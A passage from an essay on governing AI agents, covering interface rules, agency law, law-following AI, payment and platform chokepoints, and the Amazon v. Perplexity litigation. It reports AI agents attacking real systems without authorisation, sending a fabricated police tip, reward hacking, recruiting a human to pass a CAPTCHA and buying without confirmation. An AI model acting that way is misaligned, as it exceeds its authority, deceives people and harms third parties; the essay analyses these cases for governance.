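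Events so far mostly fit this argument. Companies built and merged communication protocols without government orders, while the tools for dealing with harm to others fell behind. But Chan's examples from finance suggest that waiting for evidence is risky. US regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and the council that monitors risks across the financial system was created after the 2008 crisis. Chan accepts that bringing companies together could be worthwhile even if they are likely to manage without it. Circuit breakers seem a good place to start, because companies can hardly negotiate them during an emergency.

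### Regulating what the user sees

Governments could also regulate the screens through which people use agents. Many countries already require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and the company has to build a working system behind the button. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, argue that rules for agents' interfaces could similarly force changes underneath. They examined 22 agentic systems and found six features that regulators could require:

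- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user supervises directly and the agent collects less information while it handles something sensitive, such as a bank account
- rules that users can set for themselves, for instance on when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that users can inspect and correct
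- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is holding.

Some of these features would put existing proposals into practice. A spending cap, for example, is only useful if the user can find where to set it. Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have the least reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like to see it, but few show the state of the sandbox. Feng and colleagues also want safety institutes and outside evaluators to test whether the features work.

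A required feature can comply with the rule without protecting anyone. The reasoning an agent displays may not be what drove its actions, and a user in watch mode may be looking at something else. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend testing the effects on real users. They also warn that a poor measure of a sandbox's condition could give false reassurance. A display that tracked only escapes would have shown no problems throughout the AI Security Institute's July test, because the agents attacked real targets without breaking out of the sandbox.

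## Agents as delegates: principal-agent economics and agency law

People who hand work to someone else have long had trouble checking it. Shareholders see little of what a chief executive does, and a client often can't tell whether an investment adviser made a good decision or a lucky one. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt argues that lessons economists and lawyers have learned from these relationships also apply to AI agents.

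Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the work the agent. They study what goes wrong when the two have different information or aims. Kolt's main economic source is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 article on the theory of the firm. The legal source is the common law of agency, the rules judges developed for people who act on behalf of others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules, defines agency in section 1.01 as a relationship in which both sides agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control.

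An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it qualifies this with "at present". Kolt therefore uses agency law to think about AI agents, without claiming that courts already apply it to them. The rules of agency law are still a useful record of what people have needed from those who act for them.

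### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling divided agency costs into monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example when a builder buys a guarantee that pays the customer if the work is never finished. Residual loss is the harm that remains despite both.

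Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has an AI agent make 1,000 purchases. The agent gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50, so the company loses $1,000 if nobody checks. An employee can check every purchase for $600 and catch 80% of the mistakes. Checking only the riskiest fifth of purchases costs $120 and catches 60% of the mistakes.

| Purchases checked | Cost of checking | Remaining loss | Total |
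|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| Riskiest fifth | $120 | $400 | $520 |
| Random fifth | $120 | $840 | $960 |

Checking everything lets the fewest mistakes through, but it costs the company $280 more overall than checking the riskiest fifth, because the additional checks cost $480 and prevent only another $200 of losses. If each mistake cost more than $120, checking everything would be the cheapest option.

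The savings depend on knowing which purchases are risky. An employee who checks a random fifth of purchases sees only a fifth of the mistakes and catches 16% of all mistakes, which is hardly better than not checking. This supports reserving human approval for the few actions most likely to do serious damage, as long as someone can identify them in advance.

Bonding costs are zero in this example. If the deployer bought insurance so that it could promise refunds, the premium would count as a bonding cost, and customers would probably end up paying it. The table includes only the company's costs. A seller that has to take back unwanted goods also bears a cost, but the company has no reason to spend money preventing that cost unless the seller can make the company pay for it.

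### Kolt's four problems

Kolt's first problem is information asymmetry: the agent knows things the principal doesn't. A job applicant knows more about their own abilities than the employer does, and after hiring them the employer may still struggle to judge their work. Likewise, a business can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose AI assistant can handle a specialised task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. Human agents must by law tell their principals important facts, including their own breaches of duty. This duty is hard to apply to AI agents because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Models can also withhold information or flatter their users.

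Authority is a problem because instructions are nearly always ambiguous. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which platform, what to sell or how to market it. Agency law would require a human agent to work out what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. But each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

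The duty of loyalty forbids human agents to secretly profit from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. It also means the principal doesn't have to list every possible betrayal in advance. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an AI agent can still fail its user, for instance by using private information for marketing. Kolt suggests, among other things, presuming that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. This test would be weak if the agent could make up a good explanation, which Shavit and colleagues considered likely.

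The last problem is delegation to sub-agents. A human agent can usually appoint a sub-agent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. A developer could adopt a similar default for AI agents, but this would leave open whether a sub-agent should report to the agent that started it or to the user, who probably knows much less about what it is doing. AI agents can also delegate to people. Researchers testing GPT-4 used it to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

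### Why instructions have gaps

Better drafting would not remove all the ambiguity from the $1 million instruction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter.

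Developers have the same trouble with reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for collecting points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a worker paid under a contract for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, employers and other people penalise those who carelessly break things. These outside rules add implied terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't include those terms.

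Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need a way to consult outside norms. They don't think a developer could install a fixed list of norms instead, because the right action depends on the situation. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients.

Economists have also found that rewarding what is easy to measure can worsen work that is hard to measure. A teacher paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if a developer rewards a shopping agent only for low prices, the agent may buy from sellers who never deliver.

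Language models have changed this problem since 2018, because they are trained on a great deal of text about human norms. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows that this training isn't always enough. A human worker would almost certainly have understood that the job did not include inventing evidence about a murder.

### Agents with more than one master

Gaps in instructions matter more when someone other than the user can influence how the agent fills them. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "shadow principals", the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may shape an agent without its user noticing. An agent that appears to work for the user while favouring one of these parties is a "double agent". A human equivalent is a travel agent who takes secret commissions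 from hotels, which the duty of loyalty forbids.

A shadow principal can influence the agent through its training or through the information it receives while working. Stocker and Lehr expect commercial pressure on agents to grow, because if agents browse for people, fewer people will see the advertisements on websites, and advertisers may spend their money on influencing agents instead. Users with enough skill and data can build or customise their own agents, but most people will have to use what companies offer. Users also trust a good agent more, which makes them more vulnerable if it later acts against their interests.

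The checks in the purchasing example could miss an expensive bias of this kind, because no single purchase would look wrong. If the 1,000 purchases cost $100 each on average and the agent overpaid by 1% to favour a partner of its developer, the company would lose $1,000, as much as all the agent's ordinary mistakes cost it.

Stocker and Lehr make an economic argument and do not measure how often agents favour someone other than their users. They think transparency would solve only part of the problem, and want systems for measuring whether agents serve their users and what kind of deals the agents make. Testers could start by giving the same shopping list to several companies' agents and comparing what they buy.

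### Do pay, supervision and punishment still work?

Principals have traditionally controlled agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three work less well on AI agents. The most obvious reason is that software has no interests, so neither pay nor the threat of a lawsuit can motivate it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money."

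A developer could try to make an agent pursue money, but Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would carry this risk by design, since they would own assets that they could lose to fines. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus does not fix.

This objection is right about wages and fines, but an agent can have a conflict of interest with its user without having human desires. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out in 2018 that a system trained on a flawed reward will pursue that reward even at the user's expense. In an Anthropic experiment, for example, a model trained in environments that rewarded cheating went on to attack outside systems in simulated tests. Incentives do affect AI systems, but mainly during training, when the developer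 controls them. A user therefore has less influence over an AI agent than an employer has over an employee.

Kolt argues that agents may act too quickly, too unpredictably or on too large a scale for people to monitor. Using people to check systems that are supposed to outperform them is also somewhat self-defeating. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have similar weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's July test supports Kolt's concern, since the agents acted without authorisation for up to three days before anyone noticed.

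However, an agent's past actions can be easier to review than a person's. Kolt notes that developers can make agents record their activities automatically and run experiments on them that would be impossible with human workers. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised break-ins, and no employer has a comparable record of its staff. Kolt's claim therefore seems more convincing for live supervision by people than for later investigations.

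A human agent who misbehaves can be dismissed, sued or lose their reputation, and the threat of this also deters others. Kolt doubts that such threats would deter an AI agent, and notes that shutting one down may disrupt important work that depends on it. But a developer can retrain a model and change the behaviour of every new instance, which no employer can do with its staff. Penalties can also still deter the companies behind the agents, because they care about money and their reputations.

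The theory's remedies need a lot of adjustment, but it is arguably still useful because it can diagnose problems it can't cure. Suppose a shopping agent buys an unwanted plane ticket, as in the cheesecake example. The user sees the same charge whatever the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. If the agent misunderstood the request, the developer needs to make it more competent. If nobody limited what it could buy, the deployer should have set its authority more carefully. If the airline paid the developer for sales, the problem is disloyalty, and a spending limit would not remove the bias.

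### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

One of Kolt's three principles for governing AI agents is inclusivity, which means that an agent should take account of people other than its user. An agent perfectly loyal to a fraudster is dangerous, and even an honest shopkeeper's agent might set unfair prices. The law already deals with some divided duties, for instance by requiring a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

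Inclusivity is the least developed of the principles. The members of "society" are harder to identify than the beneficiaries of a trust. Kolt leaves open, for example, what should happen when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent come from the same company. Inclusivity is also in tension with loyalty. If an agent is built to put its developer's idea of the public good ahead of the user's wishes, the user may see little difference between the developer and a shadow principal.

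Kolt's discussion of visibility draws on the identifiers, monitoring and logs that Chan and colleagues proposed, and on proposals to give auditors more access to the underlying models.

To assign liability, Kolt would consider which companies or people could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to put it right. Under agency law, a principal is liable for harmful acts it authorised and for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI could make a developer liable for training an agent carelessly, or a deployer liable for letting it spend money without adequate controls.

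Copying agency law too closely could backfire. A principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company might escape liability by supervising its AI agents less. Agency law also generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and the developer of an unpredictable agent could argue that the harm it caused was unforeseeable. The law expects more care from specialists, which could discourage large developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies that may do it less safely.

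Kolt's two tests for who should pay can also give different answers. If a small deployer forgets to set a spending limit, the deployer has the best chance to prevent the resulting harm, but the large developer is better able to pay for it. Kolt does not say which test should take priority.

### Making the agent itself follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets a more definite limit on loyalty, proposing that AI agents serve their principals but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the principal. The paper mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, especially those that work for governments.

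Their argument starts from the rule that a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. An employee who commits an unlawful act is personally liable even if the boss ordered it. Agency law can therefore assume that agents have legal duties of their own, a point that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, also emphasises. Software has no such duties, so replacing employees with AI agents removes a safeguard. A tax official ordered to misuse someone's records might refuse, if only from a fear of prosecution that an AI henchman would not have.

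O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They call an entity with such duties a "legal actor", which need not be a legal person. In reply to the objection that AI agents are only tools, they imagine a knife that could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract. Developers and users would remain responsible for ensuring that their agents followed the law.

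Because the proposal relies on designing agents to follow the law, it largely avoids the problem that punishment does not deter software. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to company law, under which states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would first have to show that it follows the law. In many other settings, penalties for building or using AI henchmen might be enough.

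One difficulty is that many offences require a guilty state of mind, and it is controversial whether AI agents have mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from outside evidence, which for an AI agent could include its instructions and written reasoning. Alternatively, the law could apply to conduct alone, regardless of intention. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it has mental states.

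The rule about conduct looks safer. Mythos 5 mistakenly reasoned that its targets were simulated, and a court that took this reasoning at face value might conclude that the agent did not intend to harm anyone real. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn against treating the absence of guilty thoughts in an agent's reasoning as evidence of innocence.

They also argue that the law is a more legitimate limit than values chosen by a developer. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, whose output the company had tried to make more diverse, portrayed German soldiers from 1943 as people of various races. The episode fed suspicions that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Laws made by elected legislatures have a better claim to bind everyone, although they were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless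 when humans take them may do damage at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. An agent could also follow the law and still quietly favour its developer's partners.

It is unclear whether anyone can build an agent that reliably follows the law. Language models can already read and reason about laws as written, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. But models may still disobey the laws they understand, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no existing technique guarantees that an agent will keep to the limits people set. Mythos 5, for example, often attacked even where it could recognise the harm when asked.

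Customers may not insist on lawful agents either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not rejected them. Some customers might even prefer an agent that would break the law for them. This is a good reason to start with governments, which can set conditions for the agents they use.

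O'Keefe and colleagues consider core criminal and constitutional law more important than niche rules, and do not demand that agents obey every law perfectly. They leave open exactly which laws should count and how much legal risk an agent may take. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to present a consensus.

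## Payment networks, platforms and model providers as points of control

An agent that ignores the law may still need a way to pay, a shop that will serve it and a model to run on. When only a few firms provide one of these services, it is a chokepoint, because those firms can set conditions even for agents that behave badly.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), Denton argues that payments would be a good point of control. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations division and wrote the article for Bank Underground, a blog where staff give their own views. The article compares payments with the advanced chips used to train AI models. Regulators took an interest in chips because few companies make them, and because regulators can count them, detect large stocks of them and deny them to a buyer. Denton argues that payments have the same advantages.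 Every payment has an amount and leaves a record, most payments pass through a small number of networks, and those networks can refuse them.

Chip controls apply mainly while a developer is training a model, but a finished model can become much more capable when someone connects it to tools. Denton treats money as one of these tools. An agent with money could hire people for work it can't do, buy computing power to run more copies of itself, or advertise to change what people think of AI.

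Governments already use payment networks to enforce rules. They require banks to verify their customers, watch for money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions. Denton points out that such enforcement doesn't have to work perfectly, as long as it makes the unwanted activity difficult enough.

Denton also suggests that withdrawing financial access could act as a "kill switch", because an AI system can't operate at a meaningful scale without that access. This is plausible for an agent that runs a business but much less so for one that breaks into computers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test had to buy anything to submit malicious code, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police cost nothing to send.

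### What a bank can control and what it can't see

Denton proposes a two-tier system that leaves people's control over their own money unchanged and separately limits what agents can do. The article lists five possible controls. The examples and gaps in the table are illustrative.

| Control | Example with a shopping agent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering wallets that agents control | The bank opens a wallet only after linking the agent to a verified customer | An agent that uses the customer's ordinary card |
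| Managing APIs more strictly | The agent pays through an interface that the bank can close without affecting people | An agent that clicks through a website as a person would |
| Limiting purpose, value or volume | The wallet allows £200 a month, for groceries only | A bad purchase within the limit |
| Flagging unusual payments | The bank holds an order for 40 gift cards until the customer confirms it | Harm that consists of normal-looking payments |
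| Preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency | The bank suspends all agent wallets while an attack spreads | An agent that already has what it needs |

The customer's bank approves or declines a card payment within seconds, so it can apply most of these controls before any money moves. But it usually sees only the amount, the time and the shop. It doesn't see what the user asked for, and it often doesn't see what the agent bought.

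One of Denton's own examples shows how much this leaves out. A Washington Post journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. The journalist's bank would probably have seen an ordinary grocery order. A $30 limit would have blocked it, but also many purchases the journalist wanted. OpenAI could have noticed the missing confirmation much more easily because it could see the conversation.

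Like the spending caps described earlier, wallet limits need a running total for each customer. One bank can easily add up the wallets it has issued, but a customer who has wallets at ten banks would avoid the limit unless the banks shared information.

The two tiers are hardest to keep apart when an agent types its user's card number into a website, because the payment looks the same as one the user made. Authenticated delegation lets an honest user give an agent its own limited permission, but it doesn't stop anyone from giving an agent their card number instead.

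Agents could also use cryptocurrency to avoid the banks. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, so an agent paid in cryptocurrency will at some point need an exchange to convert it into ordinary money. Even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs, such as exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). This argument is strong for an agent that has to pay a landlord or a factory, but it would be weaker if sellers of computing power accepted cryptocurrency and spent it with other businesses that did the same. Denton accepts that cryptocurrency might need different solutions.

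These controls are attractive partly because authorities can relax them if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. The effects on individual users are harder to reverse. Even if a bank restores a suspended wallet the next day, the user may already have missed a rent payment. Denton leaves open who should have the power to suspend. A central bank might hold it for emergencies that threaten the financial system while consumer regulators oversee wallet registration, or a new authority could do both.

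### Amazon v. Perplexity

Online shops can refuse agents too, and Amazon's attempt to do so led to the first major court case on the subject. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described how the assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the browser on the user's own computer.

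Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. The companies mainly disagreed about the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when a user had activated the assistant, information Amazon could have used to block the assistant.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to avoid the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that agents making purchases for customers must operate transparently, and that Perplexity had no permission to use "disguised or obscured" ones. Amazon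 sued a few days later. In its complaint, Amazon compared Comet to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal (2025), while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and thereby caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district court judge found that Amazon would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, the judge held that a user's permission did not give Perplexity authorisation from Amazon. The judge had earlier indicated that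 the case was close. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court put the order on hold.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction without deciding whether the user's permission was enough. It held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The court took its clearest technical description from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive information from the user's computer and send instructions to it. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the assistant, a tool used by the customer, could not be the one gaining access.

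Neither of the main precedents quite fitted. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges had assumed, without examining the question, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. In the other case, a browser extension had passively collected data that Facebook sent to its users, and a district court found no access. Comet's assistant does more than collect data, but like the extension, it works from the user's machine.

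The judges also took into account that this is a criminal law, which courts must interpret narrowly where it is ambiguous. On Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first from a federal appeals court on how such laws apply to agents, but it concerned only a preliminary injunction and the word "access". The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and that Perplexity might still be liable in other ways, for example under tort law. They also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the assistant so closely that it would count as gaining access itself. An agent's design could therefore decide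 a case. If a shopping agent's browser runs on its developer's servers, it would connect to Amazon from there, and the developer could not rely on Perplexity's main argument.

### From hacking law to terms of service

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that do damage and that the ruling weakened their power to set terms, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

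The judges had noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon now appears to be doing so. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could reopen the question of access, because the ruling was limited to the facts before the court. The case is back in the district court, and the appeals court's decision leaves Perplexity free to operate the assistant in the meantime.

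Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it wrote that the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

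TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs in the Perplexity appeal.

Terms of service and hacking law affect different people. The customer agreed to Amazon's conditions, while the developer of the agent may have agreed to nothing. Amazon can ask a court to hold the developer responsible for encouraging customers to break the conditions, but the simplest penalty is to suspend the customer's account. The customer could then lose their order history and stored purchases because of how a browser identified itself. Amazon has a commercial reason not to punish its customers, which may be why it starts with a popup.

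### Cutting off the model

Model providers can also stop an agent, because most agents depend on a model that runs on the provider's servers. If the provider closes the account, the agent stops working, even if its task doesn't involve money. The provider can also see the user's instructions, unless it has agreed not to monitor them, so it is more likely than a bank to tell a bad purchase from a good one.

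Closing an account can also cut off users who have done nothing wrong. If one customer of a small travel company uses its booking agent for fraud, the model provider may be able to identify only the travel company's account. Closing that account would stop the agents of every other customer, some of them halfway through a booking. A provider could avoid this by requiring deployers to give each user a separate identifier, though this would somewhat reduce the users' privacy. The fraudster could also move to another provider, or to an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off.

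Model providers have conflicts of interest. A company that sells access to its model may also sell a travel or coding agent that competes with its customers' products. It could cut off a rival and give safety as the reason, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether that was the real reason.

### The case for private gatekeepers

Payment networks, platforms and model providers can act much faster than a court or a regulator. Amazon began blocking Muse in the same month that Meta introduced it, while the Perplexity case took nine months to reach an appeal ruling on a preliminary question. That is too long to wait when an agent is draining accounts. Banks also already know who their customers are, and they have staff and software for spotting fraud. A new public agency would have to build all this from nothing.

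Gatekeepers also bear some of the harm when agents make mistakes. A shop has to handle returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing, even if another company built the agent. According to Customer Experience Dive, Amazon's side complains that outside agents lack customers' shopping histories and often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On this view, a customer who lets an agent use their account can't consent on behalf of the business that has to serve it.

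Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, at least in the appeal. The Ninth Circuit found the damage to the shopping experience rather abstract, since customers choose to use the assistant and may blame it for its mistakes. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks that other researchers had reported, according to Perplexity, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's. Asking agents to identify themselves still seems reasonable, because a shop shouldn't have to wait for a serious attack before it can do so, but a complete ban needs stronger evidence.

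### The case for agents that answer only to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that the companies best placed to control agents will use this power for themselves. They define a platform agent as one that a dominant or aspiring platform controls and designs to serve its own interests. They expect such agents to be the default, because platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. Many of the platforms' aims would make them shadow principals, the previous section's term for parties that influence an agent without its user noticing.

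Their first worry is surveillance. Targeted advertising today mostly works statistically, and any one person usually ignores it. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and news would know that person as well as a close friend does, and a company could use this knowledge to manipulate that person individually.

The agent could also favour the platform's own products or those of advertisers. People can now sometimes avoid a platform's influence by doing their own research, or by booking a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. They will do less of this as they leave more decisions to an agent. Switching agents would also become harder, because a new one would lack the years of experience that made the old one useful.

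Amazon would have commercial reasons to block Perplexity's Comet even if Comet were perfectly safe. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at sponsored listings. Amazon also launched its own agents that year. These incentives don't prove that its security concerns are insincere.

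Kapoor and colleagues propose agent advocates, which would act only for their users. An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform could read its data. It could visit a platform and bring back useful information without the advertising and tracking. If a buyer and a seller each had an advocate, the two advocates could deal directly and rely less on a marketplace that profits from both sides. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting agents, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

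Comet is a weak example of an advocate for users, though Perplexity defends it as a matter of user choice. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, and the company could one day sell advertisers influence over what the assistant buys. Letting new companies challenge Amazon would give users more choice of whom to trust, but it wouldn't make those companies act in users' interests.

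An agent that is a true advocate for its user would also be harder to govern. If it runs on the user's own machine with a model that nobody else controls, no provider can inspect its instructions or cut it off. That would appeal to fraudsters as well as honest users. Banks and shops would then matter more as points of control, because few others would remain.

### A right to delegate

An agent that acts as a user's advocate is of little use if every large website blocks it. One remedy would be a delegation right, a legal right for people to do through an agent of their choice whatever they may do themselves. Perplexity's position comes close to this. According to PYMNTS, it argued that the March injunction would let any platform block outside agents regardless of what users want. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes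 how civil liberties groups also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. But the August ruling doesn't give users a delegation right. It prevents Amazon from using one law against Perplexity, but doesn't require Amazon to give Perplexity's assistant access.

The argument for the right is strongest where the agent does what its user could have done with more effort. A blind customer might find an agent far easier to use than a crowded shopping page, and Amazon loses little by serving one more order. The argument is weaker where a platform relies on that effort to limit use. A shop that sells concert tickets at two per person relies on people getting tired and stopping, which agents don't do. A workable right would therefore need exceptions for high volumes of requests, for activities that depend on a person taking part, and for genuine security risks, though platforms would try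 to stretch the security exception to cover everything.

### Know Your Agent

Banks must follow "know your customer" rules, which require them to establish who a customer is before opening an account. "Know Your Agent" extends the idea to software agents. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or shop would check which company built or operates it, which verified person or business it acts for, what that party has allowed it to do, and whether it has a record of causing trouble. The bank or shop could then admit the agent with suitable limits and keep checking that the permission still stands.

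The identifiers and delegation tokens described earlier already provide much of the technology. The difficulty is getting agents to declare themselves. Perplexity had little reason to declare its assistant, because Amazon would have used the declaration to block it, and scammers have even less reason to declare their agents.

For agents that don't declare themselves, limits have to apply to the action, regardless of who takes it, so that a site doesn't need to work out whether a visitor is a machine. In an invented example, a shop lets a verified agent check 1,000 prices an hour and place orders of up to £500. Every other visitor can check 60 prices an hour, and any order above £100 or to a new address requires a code from the account holder's phone. An agent posing as a person could still shop, but only at the pace of a busy human, and it couldn't empty the account without involving the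 account holder.

This is a better response to hidden agents than trying to detect them, which is likely to lead to the contest Amazon describes, where each new barrier is soon bypassed. It is slightly inconvenient for people, who now need their phones to buy an expensive lamp, and it still misses scams that need only one small payment.

As with agent channels, the higher limits also give honest developers a reason to declare their agents. But a shop that bans every declared agent shuts out honest developers and encourages the rest to hide their agents.

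### Making private control accountable

Payment companies have cut off unpopular customers before. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US government documents, although no court had ordered them to. An agent's user could lose access in the same way and might never learn why.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive offers a possible remedy. It requires banks to let licensed outside services access a customer's account when the customer agrees. A bank can refuse a service for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, but it must normally tell the customer why, report the refusal to the regulator and restore access once the reason no longer applies. A similar rule for agents would still let gatekeepers block an agent within seconds, but would require them to justify the decision afterwards. Amazon's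 popup gives customers notice and a reason, but doesn't specify what Meta would have to change to restore Muse's access.

Notice of a block achieves little unless someone can overturn a bad decision. Appeals should go to a person outside the team that imposed the block. Payment appeals should be decided within days, because a small firm can be badly harmed if the agent that runs its purchasing stops. Developers should be able to appeal on behalf of all affected users, since they will appeal in cases where most users won't, such as a single refused order.

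Portable credentials would reduce the harm of a wrong decision. If an independent body verified an agent and its record, a user whom one shop had turned away could take the same credential to another, and a new developer wouldn't need a platform's approval to look trustworthy. The user's preferences and history should be portable as well, since Kapoor and colleagues expect these to lock people in. But a single mistaken fraud report attached to a credential could shut an agent out everywhere, so the record should show when a report is under appeal and drop it if the appeal succeeds.

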